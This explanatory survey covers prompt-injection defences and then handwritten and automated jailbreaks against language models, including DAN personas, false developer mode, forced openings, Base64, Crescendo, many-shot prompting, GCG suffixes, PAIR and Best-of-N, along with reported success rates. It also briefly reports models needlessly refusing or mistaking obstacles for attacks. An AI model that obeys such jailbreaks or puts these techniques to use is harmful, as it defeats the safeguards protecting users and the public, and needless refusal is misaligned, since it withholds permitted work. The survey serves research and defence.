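The top five rows should not be ranked against the bottom four, because the attacks may differ. Within the tracker, attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron, an open-weight model, almost always succeeded within 15 attempts, while attacks on Google's two models almost never did. A company that picks its model on price could end up with either level of resistance without knowing it.

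The source calls for some caution. Gray Swan sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all of which make models of the kind it tests, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Nvidia, which helped write 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, makes the model with the worst injection score in the table, so partnership has not obviously led to a good score.

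Developers also publish their own injection results, but they often use different tests. VentureBeat compared documents from four companies in mid-2026. Anthropic used Gray Swan's competition benchmark, an automated attacker and an internal browser test, while OpenAI used an internal test of connections to other services. OpenAI's system card for its October models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), gives scores on indirect injection of 97.13 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80 per cent for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, as reported by 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of about 3 per cent can't be reliably compared with Opus 5's 2 per cent within 15 attempts, because the attacks and counting methods differ.

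Even a very low success rate may not protect the public, because injection is easy to repeat. A criminal who does not need a particular victim can send the same hostile email to 10,000 people. If each person's assistant has a 0.2 per cent chance of obeying it, he can expect about 20 successes.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Some defences try to make the model itself harder to fool. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed training a model to rank instructions by source. The order matches that of OpenAI's Model Spec, with text from web pages and tools last. They generated training examples in which a lower-ranked instruction either fits the higher-ranked ones or conflicts with them. If a user asks for a translation and then asks for it in verse, the model should comply. If a web page contains an instruction to email the user's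 files to a stranger, the model should answer as though it had never read that instruction.

The ranking is still only a learned tendency, so attackers look for text whose source the model will misidentify. In the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, the most successful technique was to plant a passage that looked like the model's own reasoning. Other techniques imitated the markers that separate one speaker from another. Kolter has since warned of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

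OpenAI has responded by training models against an automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that attacks other models, built after the usual tests were no longer adequate for the company's latest products. GPT-Red sends an injection, sees how the target responds and tries again. It learns alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when a defender fails. A defender earns one when it resists the attack and still finishes the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. This resembles the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues developed for images, except that a trained model writes the attacks and nobody has to define in advance which changes to the text are allowed.

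GPT-Red was a much better attacker than human testers. In a copy of Gray Swan's indirect injection test, it beat GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, against 13 per cent for the humans, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports. It also rediscovered the fake reasoning trick, which worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time. OpenAI has used these attacks in training every release since GPT-5.3. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, fake reasoning worked less than 10 per cent of the time and GPT-Red's direct injections 0.05 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

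So training helps, but it doesn't stop every attack. About 3.8 per cent of a set of stronger injections still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the table above, which covers a test that OpenAI did not design, the same model failed a fifth of the time within 15 attempts. A defence that works well against the attacker used in training can work badly against another. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to published defences have repeatedly broken ones with a reported attack success rate of zero.

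In OpenAI's October scores, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of attacks in the instruction hierarchy test but only 97.13 per cent of the indirect ones. A likely reason is that the right response is less clear when the instruction is in a document. Users often want an assistant to act on what it reads, for example when a colleague's email asks for a file by noon, so the model has to judge which requests the user would want it to follow. It can also be too suspicious. OpenAI reported that, in a test, its models sometimes mistook obstacles for injection attacks.

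Developers can add further checks around the model. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, where 3.7 per cent of attacks succeeded without added safeguards. No attacks succeeded when detectors examined what the model read and a separate classifier reviewed risky actions before they took place. This is a good result, but a test of 129 scenarios cannot show that the true rate is zero. If the safeguards failed in 2 per cent of scenarios, a test of this size would still find no failures about one time in fourteen.

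### Limiting what the model can be made to do

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, does not expect these defences, even combined, to fix prompt injection completely. He lists three approaches: detecting injections, training models to put instructions ahead of data, and marking which text is data. He argues that under all three, the model still receives instructions and data as a single stream of tokens. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where a business cannot accept the remaining risk.

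His own advice is to put limits in ordinary software, which a persuasive email cannot override. He names *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on the idea. The paper presents CaMeL, a design that splits the work between two models and places a conventional program between them and the tools.

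Suppose Tarn's sales manager asks her assistant to send the latest delivery note to the address in the carrier's email. One model sees this request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the carrier's latest message, extracts an address from it, finds the delivery note and sends the note to that address. A second model then reads the email and extracts the address. An instruction in the email to search for the price list can't trigger a search, because the second model has no tools and the program's steps were fixed before it read the email.

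The attacker can still tamper with the data a step uses. If he forged an email from the carrier with his own address in it, the program would send him the delivery note. To prevent this, CaMeL labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and keeps track of these labels as the program runs. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against rules the business has written. A rule might say that company documents may go only to addresses in Tarn's own contact list. The forged address came from an outside email and is not on the list, so the program stops or asks the manager.

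This protection holds even if the second model fails to detect the attack and is completely misled by the hostile email, provided that the labels and rules are right. On AgentDojo, an agent using CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with this guarantee, a modest drop from the 84 per cent completed by an agent without it.

It may be higher elsewhere. Someone has to write CaMeL's rules, and a manager who must approve twenty messages a day may stop reading them. An open-ended request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox" is hard to plan without first reading the inbox. CaMeL also doesn't check whether the text is true. If a planted review says that a rival's kettle is better, the second model may repeat this in its summary without using any tool, and the customer may believe it.

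David C doubts that anyone can stop a model from being confused, and CaMeL does not try to. The claim for CaMeL is that a business can decide beforehand what a confused model is able to do. This is much easier to check than a success rate because it concerns ordinary program code and a written list of permissions, but the protection is only as good as that list.

### Why permissions decide the damage

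A successful injection lets the attacker do whatever the agent is allowed to do. David C equates the possible damage with the worst that could happen if the attacker had the agent's tools directly. At Tarn, an assistant that only summarises mail could mislead the manager. With access to the mailbox and permission to send, the same assistant could leak the price list, and with access to the bank account it could pay a false invoice. The possible damage differs across the three cases even though the hostile email, the model and the attack success rate might all be the same.

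In 2026 OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack a vending machine in its own office, which was run by an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of one item to 50 cents, the lowest price the agent could set, list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. No similar limit stopped the agent from cancelling an order for someone who had not placed it, although a check on who was asking would have been simple to add.

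David C relays a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who writes to Tarn is not allowed to search the sales manager's mailbox, so an assistant reading the stranger's message should not be able to either. This rule stops the theft in the worked example at step four, even if the model is fooled.

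The rule limits the products that companies most want to sell. People want an assistant that reads a stranger's message, checks it against their private calendar and sends an answer, which requires all three parts of the trifecta. A business can narrow each part, for example by showing the assistant only free and busy times, or by letting it reply to the sender but attach nothing. David C also recommends logging tool calls and investigating those that fail, because an attacker usually needs several attempts to make an injection work. He fears that companies will skip this work, as they did with SQL injection, until a similar run of breaches changes their minds.

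## Jailbreaks written by hand, from December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting anyone with a web browser talk to a safety-trained model. Users soon began writing messages in ordinary English to get round its refusals and posting the ones that worked. These jailbreaks needed no code and no access to the model's parameters.

### "Do Anything Now"

The most famous of these messages was "Do Anything Now", or DAN. In it, the user told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN who did not have to obey OpenAI's rules, then asked the character the forbidden question. Some versions added a game in which DAN lost points for every refusal and won them back by answering.

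For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites over the following year, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023. Most of the writers were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79 per cent did so only once, but 28 posted them over more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection.

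When Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by wording, they found several strategies besides the plain persona. One large group of prompts claimed that ChatGPT was running in a "developer mode" where the usual rules did not apply. Others set the question in a fictional world, or asked for two characters, with the second always contradicting the first. The average jailbreak was about 555 tokens long, 1.5 times as long as an ordinary shared prompt.

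The researchers then tested 55 of the prompts on 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, asking each question five times. On the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, the average success rate was 69 per cent, and the best prompt reached 99.8 per cent. Five prompts exceeded 95 per cent on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 also answered 41 per cent of the questions without a jailbreak, because the list included topics it seldom refused, such as political lobbying and legal advice. Some personas made it less compliant. When one prompt cast ChatGPT as a character who existed only to please men, it declined to write campaign emails that it wrote readily when asked directly.

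After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, 71 per cent of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The most effective ones still worked in 48 per cent of cases, and when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in these prompts, the rate rose to 86 per cent. This suggests that the update relied heavily on recognising familiar wording.

### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. The paper used both to explain existing jailbreaks and design new ones.

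Chat models are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these objectives usually don't conflict. An attack based on competing objectives makes them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless instruction or writing very unlikely text.

The simplest example is a forced opening. The user asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement and then carry on with the forbidden request. The phrase is harmless, so the model writes it as instructed. In the text the model learned from, people who have just agreed enthusiastically rarely refuse in the next sentence, so the most likely continuation is the answer. Wei and colleagues checked that the phrase mattered by replacing it with a plain greeting, and the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 per cent.

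In another method, the attacker forbids the model to use words that refusals usually contain. This makes a typical refusal less likely, and once the model has begun an answer, it tends to continue. The method worked on 25 per cent of requests to GPT-4, but never worked when the researchers reversed the instructions to encourage apologies and warnings.

DAN and similar personas also exploit competing objectives. They surround the question with detailed instructions on how to play the character, and many require the answer to start with a label such as the character's name, which works as a forced opening. False authority exploits competing objectives too. A claim that developer mode is on looks like an instruction from someone entitled to change the rules. In a milder version, the user says that the request is for teaching or research. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*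 (2026) explains that this strengthens the model's tendency to help relative to its tendency to refuse.

Wei and colleagues doubted that more training of the same kind would solve this. They say GPT-4 was based on the training method OpenAI published for InstructGPT, which penalises the model for moving too far from its pretrained version. Even during safety training, then, the model has to balance refusing harmful requests against continuing text as it did before.

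### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unfamiliar form but have learned to refuse such requests only in more familiar ones. This is called mismatched generalisation.

Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A sentence in Base64 looks like nonsense to a person, but large models learned to read it from examples on the internet. The safety training probably contained no harmful requests in this form, so the model could answer one without recognising it as something to refuse. The older GPT-3.5 couldn't read Base64 well enough for the attack to work, and 91 per cent of its replies were too confused or off-topic to count as either refusing or complying.

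Simple ciphers, words with numbers in place of letters, sensitive words split into pieces, requests for unusual output formats, and rare languages all work in a similar way. If a customer writes to Tarn's kettle assistant in a language with few speakers, the model may have read enough of that language to explain how to open the sealed base, even if almost all of its practice at refusing was in English. Wei and colleagues gave translation as an example of mismatched generalisation but did not include it among the 30 methods they tested. Developers had reported that safety training carries over between languages, but the success of Base64 was a reason to be cautious about how far it does.

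### The 2023 tests on GPT-4 and Claude

Wei and colleagues used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, so the developers had already had a chance to train against them. The researchers read the answers themselves and counted any on-topic reply as a success, whatever its quality.

| Method | Main failure it exploits | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | None | 3% | 0% |
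| Popular persona prompt | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
| False "developer mode" | Competing objectives | 53% | 0% |
| Forbidden refusal words | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Forced opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Request among many unrelated ones | Mismatched generalisation | 44% | 47% |
| Base64 | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination | Both | 94% | 84% |
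| At least one of 28 methods | Both | 100% | 100% |

Claude resisted every role-play prompt, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. The training was rather imprecise, since Claude also refused a harmless question placed in the same prompts. The training also failed to stop attacks that used Base64. The strongest attacks combined several methods. The researchers tested them on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks, and at least one of the three best attacks succeeded on 96 per cent of these for GPT-4 and 99 per cent for Claude.

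These experiments show that the two ideas are useful for finding jailbreaks. The experiments are weaker evidence about what happens inside a model, because Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data or parameters of GPT-4 and Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two ideas as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of jailbreaks as insufficiently understood.

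### Crescendo: one small step at a time

All of these attacks fit in one message. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) described an attack called Crescendo that spreads the request over a conversation. The attacker starts with an innocent question about the general subject. Each later message asks for a little more, usually by referring to something the model has just written.

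A Tarn customer might ask about the history of electric kettles, then which early designs had sealed bases, then how repairmen of the time dealt with the second one on the list, and finally whether the assistant could turn that into notes for a workshop. He never asks outright how to open a sealed base. The assistant supplies the sensitive details itself, and each request is only slightly bolder than the last one it accepted. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which someone who has agreed to a small favour becomes more likely to agree to a bigger one.

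The researchers, all at Microsoft, tried Crescendo by hand on seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, with ten tasks for each. It succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of these, both on Google's Gemini service, a separate filter caught the output, and the researchers confirmed the result without the filter. They allowed themselves up to four attempts per task, and usually reworded a question when a model refused it. The tasks ranged from a recipe for methamphetamine to a profane rant about inflation, so the total is a poor measure of how dangerous the successes were.

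Crescendo exploits both of Wei's failures. It uses a model's tendency to continue the pattern of a conversation, especially its own part in it, in a form that safety training may not have covered. Tests at the time used only single messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found some support for this in the internal signals of models under attack. After a full Crescendo conversation, these signals looked more like those for harmless requests. When the researchers gave the model only the last message, the signals were clearly different. Crescendo also got past a defence called circuit breakers, which reacts to harmful internal signals but had been developed on single messages. The paper offers this only as a possible explanation.

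### Many-shot jailbreaking

The context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers could exploit the extra space by filling a single prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then adding the question they wanted answered at the end.

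In the test of harmful requests, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples, or "shots", but it worked consistently with 256. An attacker could ask about a subject that none of the examples covered, as long as the examples were varied. When every example was about discrimination, the attack failed on questions about deception, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. The attacker needed the interface that developers use, because the ordinary chat websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

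The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. This is also what lets a business show a model a few well-written replies and get more in the same style. Anil and colleagues found that harmful and harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve as the number of examples grew:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

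P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, n is the number of examples, and E is the average over many questions. The left-hand side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and falls towards zero as the answer becomes certain. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, and the exponent α sets how quickly the left-hand side falls as examples are added. K is the part of the left-hand side that remains however many examples are added.

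In an invented example, a model answers a single yes-or-no question to which "yes" is the harmful answer, and C is 12, α is 0.5 and K is zero. With 16 examples, the right-hand side is 12 ÷ √16 = 3, so the probability of a harmful answer is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. The table also shows the effect of safety training that doubles C and leaves α unchanged.

| Examples | Probability with C = 12 | Probability with C = 24 |
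|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006% | Almost zero |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 16 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 64 | 22% | 5% |
| 256 | 47% | 22% |

The attack still works on the retrained model, but the attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result as before. Someone who tested the model with only one or four examples would wrongly think the problem was solved.

This is roughly what Anil and colleagues observed in real training. Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not reduce the exponent α. Training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples did not reduce it either. A lasting solution would have to bring α close to zero, so that extra examples stopped helping, or raise K. With K at 3, the probability in the illustration could never exceed 5 per cent. Either is difficult to do without damaging the ordinary in-context learning that users want. The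 researchers also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had higher exponents, so attacks on them needed fewer examples.

Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. In a test with 205 examples, adding a written warning before and after the text cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent, whereas adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54 per cent. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured whether the warning made the model less useful for legitimate work. Anthropic reported in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) that it had put some mitigations in place. It acknowledged that a shorter context window would stop the attack entirely, but it did not want to take long inputs away from users.

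### Safety training and the first few words

Qi and colleagues (2024) gave another account in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to begin with a refusal, and the rest follows from that beginning. They called this "shallow safety alignment".

One piece of evidence comes from comparing a model before and after safety training. A standard measure of how far the two versions' next-token probabilities differ, at each position in an answer, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

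D = Σ p(t) · log [p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability that the safety-trained version gives to token t, q(t) is the probability from the earlier version, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two versions agree exactly. On harmful requests, D was large for the first few tokens and small after that, so once an answer was under way, the safety-trained version continued it much as the earlier version would have.

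Qi and colleagues also took models without safety training and made them more likely to start with a refusal. This small change made them appear about as safe as properly trained models. A developer could therefore run the usual tests, see refusals, and not notice that they depended on little more than the opening words.

This explains why a forced opening is so effective. Some developer interfaces let a user write the first words of the model's answer, so the attacker doesn't need a prompt that gets the model to produce them. The explanation fits Base64 attacks less well, where the model doesn't begin a refusal at all. Qi and colleagues also linked shallow alignment to fine-tuning attacks, since a little retraining can easily change the opening words.

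They proposed training the model on answers that start to comply with a harmful request and then turn into a refusal, so that it learns to stop partway. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead leaves the safety decision near the start of the answer. The model first writes a short assessment of the request and then an explicit decision, which determines what follows. In the paper's measurements, the effect of training was spread over the assessment and was strongest around the decision. *ShallowDefend* describes current models as still shallow, but it cites the 2024 study for this, so this is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

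### What still works on the models of 2026

Older handwritten jailbreaks have largely stopped working, at least on the leading models that researchers have tested. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. One set of attacks, which included Base64, ciphers, split-up words, DAN-style role-play and priming with a few examples, succeeded in 0.17 per cent of 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent on Claude Fable 5. Franco did not run this set on the newer Fable 5.1.

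Success rates have fallen too far since 2023 for differences in measurement alone to explain, but the figures are not directly comparable. Franco counted a success only when at least four of five judge models rated the answer as harmful, a stricter test than requiring only an on-topic reply. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), an apparent success rate of 100 per cent fell to 50 per cent when the answers were graded by a model rather than by a program that only looked for refusal phrases.

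Persuasion has remained more effective over time. Franco also had a model rewrite each request once, using appeals to authority, hypothetical situations or a believable role, without access to the target's responses.

| Model | One persuasive rewrite | Same, counting only attempts that drew a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 3.07% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.42% | 0.69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 9.50% |

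Telling a model to act as DAN, a persona free of all rules, rarely works any more, but a request that seems to come from a fraud investigator or a novelist sometimes does. This kind of false authority is hard to train away because real investigators and novelists ask similar questions, and a model that refused them all would be much less useful. Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, but Franco used a newer attacking model against it, so how much worse is uncertain. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that a finished product may have. The most successful attacks kept revising a prompt in response to refusals, and they belong with the automated methods that researchers began developing in 2023.

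Franco's reading of a sample of successful answers from Fable 5.1 also complicates the account of shallow alignment, because a refusal in the first few words did not guarantee a refusal in the rest. About a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and then gave the harmful content anyway. One called the request emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise".

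It is less clear how well Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking work today. *MT-JailBench* (2026) includes Crescendo among the multi-turn attacks it compares, so researchers still consider it worth testing. *Explained*, a November 2026 newspaper article by Kumari, names two examples of jailbreaks, DAN and Crescendo. It repeats Microsoft's statement that Crescendo can get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges, but does not name the models. Franco's few primed examples resemble a short many-shot attack, but their failure does not show what several hundred would do, since even Claude 2.0 resisted five.

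## Jailbreaks found by machine, from 2023

Writing a jailbreak by hand takes patience and some feel for how models respond. In 2023 researchers began writing programs to find jailbreaks. Some use a model's parameters to search for text that defeats its safety training. Others only send prompts and read the replies, as any user can. By 2026 language models were writing attack programs of both kinds.

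### Why early searches failed

Programs had been finding inputs that fool image classifiers for a decade, but searching for text was harder because tokens are discrete. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) used two existing search methods to try to make Vicuna, an open chat model, produce a toxic phrase. Even when it could choose 30 tokens of the input freely, the better method succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time.

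To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search methods were weak, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles with known solutions, using the older model GPT-2. After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama", but it may close a bracket instead if the preceding text has just opened one. The researchers tried preceding texts by brute force until one produced an unlikely next token, then tested whether the search methods could find any text with the same effect. The better method solved 11 per cent of the puzzles, and 31 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens. Since it missed most of the puzzles even though they had solutions, its failure on Vicuna was not evidence that Vicuna was safe.

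Some chat models also accept pictures, whose pixels a program can adjust in very small steps. Carlini and colleagues attacked four such models by altering the pictures, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better search method would do the same with text alone. The next month, another team with some of the same members published such a method.

### Searching for a reply that begins with "Sure"

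*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request and keeps changing the suffix until the model complies. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the reply open by agreeing to the request, rather than one that produces a particular harmful answer. This exploits the same weakness as the forced openings in handwritten jailbreaks.

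Suppose someone has the weights of Tarn's kettle assistant and wants to know how to open the sealed base. He chooses the opening "Sure, here is how to open the sealed base", and the program tries to lower this loss:

L = −log P(opening | request + suffix)

P is the probability that the assistant starts its reply with exactly those words. If P is one in a million, L is about 13.8, and if P is one in two, L is about 0.7. The opening repeats the request because, if the goal were only "Sure", the program might find a suffix that changes the subject, and the assistant would then do something else, such as tell a joke.

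The program uses the same kind of gradient-guided search that Wallace and colleagues used on GPT-2 in 2019. It estimates how much each possible token swap would lower L. It then runs the model on a sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

The gradient is needed because there are too many swaps to test. A ten-token suffix and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow about 300,000 single-token swaps at every step.

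AutoPrompt, another predecessor, picks one position in the string at each step and considers swaps only there, whereas GCG considers swaps at every position. When the goal was to make Llama 2 produce an exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded 57 per cent of the time and AutoPrompt 3 per cent.

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that worked on many requests by minimising the sum of the losses for 25 requests. They started with one request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. A single suffix then worked on 98 per cent of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84 per cent of those to Llama 2.

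### From open models to closed ones

GCG needs access to a model's parameters, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private for their main products. Zou and colleagues used it to make suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then added those suffixes to 388 harmful requests that they sent to closed models.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix made on both families | At least one of four suffixes |
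|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the last column, where the attacker had several chances per request. The test was even easier to pass for PaLM 2, because any of eight replies could count as a success. The results in the middle column are still surprising, since nobody had designed these strings for the models they worked on. Zou and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. They also found that success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, probably because the suffix was becoming too closely fitted to the open models.

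Other researchers soon questioned how general the result was. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used the same method to make new suffixes and tried them on 13 open models. Some suffixes worked on models trained only to imitate good answers, but they almost never worked on models whose safety training used comparisons between answers, such as Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Suffixes made on the smaller Llama 2 failed on the larger one, and vice versa. In one experiment, two of three suffixes failed even on the two models used to make them.

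Meade and colleagues say that this does not contradict the 2023 results. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, and they note that a company may have patched its model without telling anyone. They claim that an attacker may find a string that works on a closed model, but that most searches won't produce one that works across many models.

*AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence, found that suffixes from "failed" searches, which had barely lowered the loss, worked better on new requests than those from successful searches. It attributes this kind of universality to insufficient safety training and reports no evidence that it is built into language models. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined the models' internals and found that the most universal suffixes had an unusually strong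 influence on the last few tokens before the reply. Weakening this influence at least halved the attack's success, with little loss of usefulness.

### One model rewriting prompts for another

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter can spot them, and the method has to run the model a very large number of times. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) replaces the gradient with a second language model. In its method, PAIR, the attacking model writes a prompt in ordinary English, the target replies, and a judge program decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacking model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what went wrong, and tries again. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

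The researchers suggested in their instructions that the attacking model use logical arguments, appeals to authority or role-play, much the same strategies that people had used by hand. They used up to 90 prompts per request, in 30 separate attempts of up to three prompts each, whereas GCG used about 256,000 queries per request.

| Target | PAIR | Average of ten popular handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
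| Vicuna | 88% | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% |

PAIR had up to 90 tries per request and each handwritten prompt had one, so the comparison favours PAIR. The judge biased it in the other direction, because it missed 47 per cent of the jailbreaks that human experts recognised. An attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents.

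PAIR's prompts also transferred to other models better than GCG's. Of the PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27 per cent worked on GPT-4 (a newer version than the one in the 2023 table), compared with 4 per cent of the GCG suffixes. Chao and colleagues attribute the difference to PAIR's use of plain language. All chat models learn to respond to arguments and stories, whereas gibberish may depend on peculiarities of the model that produced it.

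### Asking again at random

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no attacking model. A program makes random changes to a request, such as odd capitals or scrambled letters, while keeping it readable, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 per cent of 159 harmful requests when asked once in plain text. It answered 41 per cent with up to 100 altered versions of each request, and 78 per cent with up to 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89 per cent at 10,000. Running 100 versions on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. The researchers checked the flagged answers by hand but counted partial help as a success.

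The formula for at least one success in N tries, 1 − (1 − p)^N, would apply here if every request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same chance p on each try. To get 41 per cent in 100 tries, p would have to be about 0.53 per cent. The formula then predicts 99.5 per cent success after 1,000 tries and practically certain success after 10,000, well above the 78 per cent that Hughes and colleagues measured. They found that this curve, known as a power law, fitted much better:

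−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. A curve through the two Claude results, at 100 and 10,000 tries, has an *a* of about 3.2 and a *b* of about 0.28.

| Tries per request | If all requests were equally hard | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 62% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 78% |

The power law rises faster at first and then much more slowly. If it continued to hold, reaching 90 per cent would take about 220,000 tries.

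The likely reason is that requests differ in difficulty. Imagine that a third of them succeed on one try in ten, a third on one in 1,000, and a third on one in 100,000. Each request follows the simple formula, but the average success rate is 22 per cent after ten tries, 37 per cent after 100, 55 per cent after 1,000 and 70 per cent after 10,000, because the easy requests soon succeed and the others need many more tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) treats as well established that averaging unequal success rates can produce a power law or something close to one. But it disputes that Best-of-N follows a clean power law, and suggests that some of the curve's shape comes from the limited number of requests in the tests.

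A power law is still useful for forecasting. From the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though they underestimated it for the weakest models. A developer can therefore estimate, without running the whole attack, how often a patient attacker would succeed.

The attack depends partly on luck. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20 per cent of the time. But over 500 tries, randomly changing the request made the attack between 3.5 and 22 times as successful as repeating it unchanged, depending on the model. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that a Best-of-N figure means little unless the tries are really different, because repeatedly sending an identical prompt to a model that always gives the same reply is only one attempt. It recommends reporting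 how many distinct replies the attack received.

### Reasoning models as attackers

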